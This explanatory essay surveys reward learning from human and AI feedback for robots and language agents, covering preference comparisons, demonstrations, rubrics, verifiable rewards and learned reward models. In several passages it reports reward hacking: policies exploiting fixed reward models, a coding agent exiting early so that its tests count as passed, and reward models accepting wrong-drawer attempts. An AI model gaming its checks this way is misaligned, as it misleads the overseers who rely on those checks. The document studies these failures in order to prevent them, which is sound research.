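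Both versions of *CroCo* used the same fixed reward model to judge answers. The paper's explanation is that the policy kept adapting to the reward model's biases. Fresh answers help only if the judge can assess them correctly. A person watching a robot can recognise a new kind of cheating, but a fixed reward model may give it a high score every time.

Repeated DPO can work with a fixed judge, but it then depends on how well that judge handles unfamiliar answers. In the most widely used versions, a language model or a classifier supplies the fresh labels, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). *Cooper* (2025) updated the reward model along with the policy and found that this countered the exploitation that often occurs with a fixed reward model. However, it used tasks with known correct answers, and few of the tasks that need human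 comparisons have those.

### What agent developers have tried

The agent experiments closest to these mostly address a different question: how to avoid the cost of new runs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent on about 21,000 pairs of attempts collected once. The starting model attempted each task several times, another model scored the attempts, and *OffSeeker* paired the best two with the worst two. The pairs show the starting model's mistakes but not any new ones the agent picks up in training.

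*Agentic-DPO* (2026) comes a little closer to fresh feedback. At each point in an expert's log, the agent proposes its own next action and is trained to prefer the expert's action to its own mistaken one. This improved small agents without any new runs. But the agent never goes more than one step from the expert's path, so the training data doesn't show where its mistake would have led 50 steps later.

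Other projects let the reward change as the agent learns. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the agent writes a short assessment to guide its next action, and training converts that assessment into a reward for the step. On three benchmarks, agents trained this way did 8% better than agents trained on the environment's reward alone. The reward comes from the agent itself, so the result is little evidence about the effect of fresh human judgement.

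### Rescoring is cheap and fresh labels are not

Rescoring suits language agents because a reward model can reread old logs without running any tools. If reading a million tokens costs a dollar, rescoring 10,000 logs of 50,000 tokens each costs 500 dollars, the same as five of the hour-long expert comparisons priced earlier.

Training on the rescored logs is harder. According to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), most reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents needs new runs from the current policy for every update, so it can't simply reuse old runs as PEBBLE does. The paper's method collects logs between rounds of deployment, then scores new replies at points in those logs without playing out the rest of the conversation. Developers could also turn rescored logs, preferably recent ones, into new DPO pairs.

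PEBBLE's exploration step is harder to copy. It uses a robot's sensor readings to measure how different two situations are, and there is no obvious equivalent for comparing two agent logs. Developers could instead get varied behavior by using different models or instructions. Rewarding an agent for doing unfamiliar things is safe only in a sealed-off copy of a computer system.

The main constraint is collecting new human labels. If each comparison takes an hour, 50 rounds of 3,285 comparisons each would take about 80 experts a year. Four rounds of 100 would take 400 hours and cost about 44,000 dollars at the earlier rates, which a large developer could afford. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest keeping the old comparisons, restarting the policy each round and expecting most of the benefit from the first three rounds.

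An AI judge could supply the many labels needed between those rounds. The experts would then be most useful reviewing the newest agent's runs, especially those the judge scores highest, because an error the agent exploits would show up there.

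## When is a comparison the wrong thing to ask for?

If experts can spare only a few hundred hours, there may be better ways to use many of those hours than comparing agents' logs. An expert can teach an agent more by showing it how to do a task than by choosing between two bad attempts, and a program can check some results with almost no human effort. Robotics researchers now also use AI models to make comparisons, which works well when the difference is obvious and less well when it is subtle. Human comparisons are most useful for work that passes every check but still isn't what anyone wanted.

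### One demonstration before the questions

Someone who demonstrates one of 1,000 possible movements can convey up to ten bits of information, whereas a comparison of two movements conveys at most one. But demonstrations are imprecise, because robot arms are hard to steer and people don't always act the way they want a robot to. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

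DemPref uses a demonstration to form a rough belief about the reward, then refines that belief with comparisons. In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the reward as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm. With the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one.

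Bıyık and colleagues also proved that putting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as putting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a program that has already seen one can choose better questions. The advantage was small but consistent in simulations.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the mixed training, and preferred that method. Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. However, people didn't find the mixed method easier, and several complained about waiting 45 seconds for each question.

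*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested the same order with neural networks on nine games. The policy first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 mostly simulated comparisons. Even with about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat imitation alone in seven games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

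In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. An untrained policy almost never reaches anything worth preferring, so nearly every pair shows two similar failures. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them.

Human labellers tried to help the policy explore by preferring clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but the policy got stuck repeating the movements they had favoured. A demonstration would have shown it the whole route.

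The researchers also generated comparisons without asking people to judge them, by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and assuming the expert's were better. This helped in the hard-to-explore games but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

### Reading other reactions as choices

People also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these reactions as choices from a set of options $C$:

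$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two clips and a $\beta$ of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback differ in their options and in what those options stand for:

| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
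|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have performed | What they performed |
| Pushing the arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the plan |
| Saying "bad" | "Good" or "bad" | What the person had expected instead |

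If a robot is about to do something worth −4 and stopping is worth 0, the formula with a $\beta$ of 1 gives a 98% chance that the person switches it off. A user who interrupts an agent just before it deletes a folder makes the same kind of choice, and the developer gets that feedback for free.

The value of $\beta$ determines how much weight each kind of evidence gets. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set it to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. With these values, if one trajectory is worth a point more than another, a person is 2.7 times as likely to choose it in a comparison, but only 1.02 times as likely to demonstrate it.

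The formula can mislead if it assumes the wrong set of options. If nobody was watching the robot, the fact that nobody switched it off is no evidence about its behaviour. A person who gives a clumsy demonstration may be able to imagine a better one but be unable to perform it with the controls.

A program can use the formula to select the kind of feedback that should be most informative for the effort it takes. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons became best later, which supports the order DemPref uses.

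Sometimes the labeller already knows the right answer and just needs a way to give it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a trainer corrects the robot's goal if it is wrong, and corrects individual actions only if the goal is right. If an agent adopts a bad plan at step 5 of a 200-step task, writing a better plan may take a minute. Comparing two complete logs that follow the bad plan would take an hour and wouldn't reveal the better plan.

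### When a program can check the result

Chat models came to be trained in the same order as DemPref, with demonstrations before comparisons. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write good answers for the model to imitate, then collected rankings. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, so in most pairs of its answers, neither would be worth reinforcing.

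Verifiable rewards broke this pattern. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on problems with checkable answers, without demonstrations or human comparisons. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. But nothing in its training checked whether its reasoning was readable, and the reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added examples to imitate at the start and later used reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

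A program can check thousands of runs that no expert has time to read, and flattery doesn't affect its results. But an agent can exploit any difference between what the program checks and what it is meant to check. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a coding agent in training had learned to exit before all the tests had run, which the test system counted as success. The trick became widespread during the training run because it was easier than writing correct code.

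Long tasks also bring back the credit problem described earlier, because a single pass or fail covers hundreds of actions.

Some requirements are easy to write down but hard to program. A *rubric* lists them as criteria, and another model decides whether each one is met. If $c_j$ is 1 when criterion $j$ is met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, a simple reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

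For an agent repairing a program, the rubric might give 5 points for fixing the bug, 3 for leaving unrelated files alone and 2 for an honest closing message. An agent would score 0.7 if it fixed the bug but deleted an unrelated folder and admitted doing so. A second agent would score 0.5 if it failed to fix the bug, admitted that and did no damage. Most users would probably prefer the second agent, so the developer should treat serious damage as a veto instead of subtracting points for it, much as Yue and colleagues did with unsupported claims.

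Rubrics still depend on a model to read the log, so they have all the weaknesses of AI judges described earlier. They also cover only what their writers thought to include.

### What a passing test leaves out

Later in 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found that none of the passing solutions was ready to use without changes. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and messy code. Newer models are much more capable, but a higher pass rate wouldn't by itself show that these problems were gone.

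Side effects are easy to miss too. Luo and colleagues trained a robot with a program that checked whether the middle drawer was open. The share of runs in which the robot opened the drawer above rose by 5 percentage points. In most of these additional runs the middle drawer was open as well, so the program counted them as successes and didn't penalise them. The increase is only just statistically significant, and it didn't appear when training began from a different policy with a slightly different completion reward.

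For a language agent, a check may also miss problems of scope, such as rewriting half a program to fix one line, or of manner, such as a closing message that buries the important part. Knowing when to ask the user is especially hard to check, because an agent that asks ten questions can produce the same final program as one that asks two, and one that asks none may guess correctly. A labeller who compares the runs can weigh the interruptions against the risk of a wrong guess.

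R2E-Gym, a 2025 project by Naman Jain, Jaskirat Singh and colleagues, combined tests with a learned judge to choose among an agent's attempts at a software problem. The agent made up to 26 attempts at each problem. Another model wrote the tests. The judge was a model trained on successful and failed runs, and it read the log of each attempt to estimate the chance that the attempt had succeeded.

With a single attempt, the agent solved about 34% of the problems. Choosing by tests alone or by the judge alone raised this to between 42% and 43%, and using the judge to make a shortlist and the tests to pick from it raised it to 51%. Correct and incorrect repairs often passed the same tests, and the judge put too much weight on style, so the tests and the judge could correct some of each other's mistakes. The judge had learned from records of success, not from people's preferences, so the result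 doesn't show how much human comparisons would add.

Developers could use automated tests to decide which pairs of runs an expert should compare. Suppose an agent passes its tests in 30% of runs. In a random pair, one run passes and the other fails 42% of the time, and the tests can usually settle those pairs. Both runs pass 9% of the time, and only a comparison can show which of them did the job without unwanted changes. Both fail in the remaining 49%, where a short demonstration might teach more. Experts could therefore compare only the pairs in which both runs pass. Otherwise, most of the reward model's data would reflect a difference that the tests already measure. Some pairs in which only one run passes would still need spot checks, in case the passing run cheated.

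### Letting a vision-language model choose

AI models can also make comparisons directly. *Vision-language models* take images as well as text, so they can compare pictures of a robot's work. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gave such a model two images and a one-sentence goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole. The model first described how well each image met the goal, then chose one or answered that there was no clear difference. A reward model then learned from these choices in the usual way.

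On six of seven simulated tasks, this worked at least as well as comparisons computed from the true reward. In one task it worked better, apparently because the hand-written reward also gave the robot credit for grasping a cube that it only had to push. Asking the model for a score between 0 and 1 was less effective. In the drawer task, the model gave almost every image a 0, and the reward model learned to always output 0.

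These were favourable conditions. A single image was enough to judge each task, and in three tasks the researchers made the robot invisible to focus the model on the object, which meant the model couldn't judge how the robot moved. The model also made more mistakes when the two images showed similar amounts of progress, which are the comparisons needed once a robot is nearly competent.

Later findings differ on whether models should compare or rate. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings make better use of a model's answers than comparisons do. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found that ratings and comparisons of the same robot attempts often conflict, and that the comparisons fit human preferences better. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, so ratings may provide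 more information per question even if they are less accurate.

Another problem is that vision-language models are often overconfident when they choose between robot videos, as *DAPPER* (2025) notes. Developers who send people only the cases where the model is uncertain would therefore miss many of its mistakes. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses such models to reduce human feedback but does not eliminate it.

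### One reward model for many robots

The latest step is to train one reward model on many robots and reuse it for new tasks. The main difficulty is a lack of recorded failures, because people mostly record robots doing things correctly. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the task was to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, their smaller model's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

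They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. A person said whether each attempt had succeeded, and two AI models rated it from 1 to 5.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gaps between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance. Google's general model for robotics clearly did worse.

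In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of policies trained with it. This seems to contradict the case of the spinning arm, whose reward model was very accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that Lee's robots started with policies learned from demonstrations, and training adjusted only the random noise that those policies turn into movements. The robots could therefore do little that the original policy wouldn't have done, much as the KL penalty keeps a chat model near its starting point. Starting from demonstrations may make an imperfect reward model safer to use.

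Robometer, the reward model that Luo and colleagues tested, uses comparisons as well as progress scores. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, without collecting any new human preferences. The comparisons rank a successful attempt above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds.

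One experiment tested what the comparisons added by measuring how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, a model trained only on progress scores got 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. A failed attempt has no obvious progress score at each moment, but it is still clearly worse than a success.

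On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for training with RoboReward. The researchers attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object. Luo and colleagues later found a similar flaw in Robometer. In one test, Robometer's success detector accepted 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of those that opened the right one.

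### Where human labellers are still needed

AI labellers can already replace people for much of the easy work. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad training data. Their step-by-step scores were less reliable, because they tended to rise as an attempt went on whether or not the robot was making progress. None of the judges indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. The survey also cites a real-robot experiment in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that people rejected.

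*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that robot reward models can score the same attempt differently when someone rephrases the instruction. Developers can test for this without human labels by rewording each request and checking whether the scores change.

Finding systematic errors in judgement requires labels that people trust, but far fewer than training does. For example, Robometer's accuracy at ranking successes above failures fell from 85% for failures in general to 54% for wrong-drawer failures. About 50 comparisons of each kind would usually reveal a gap that large, since the standard error of each accuracy would be seven percentage points or less. If each comparison of agent logs takes an hour, checking one suspected weakness this way would take about 100 hours.
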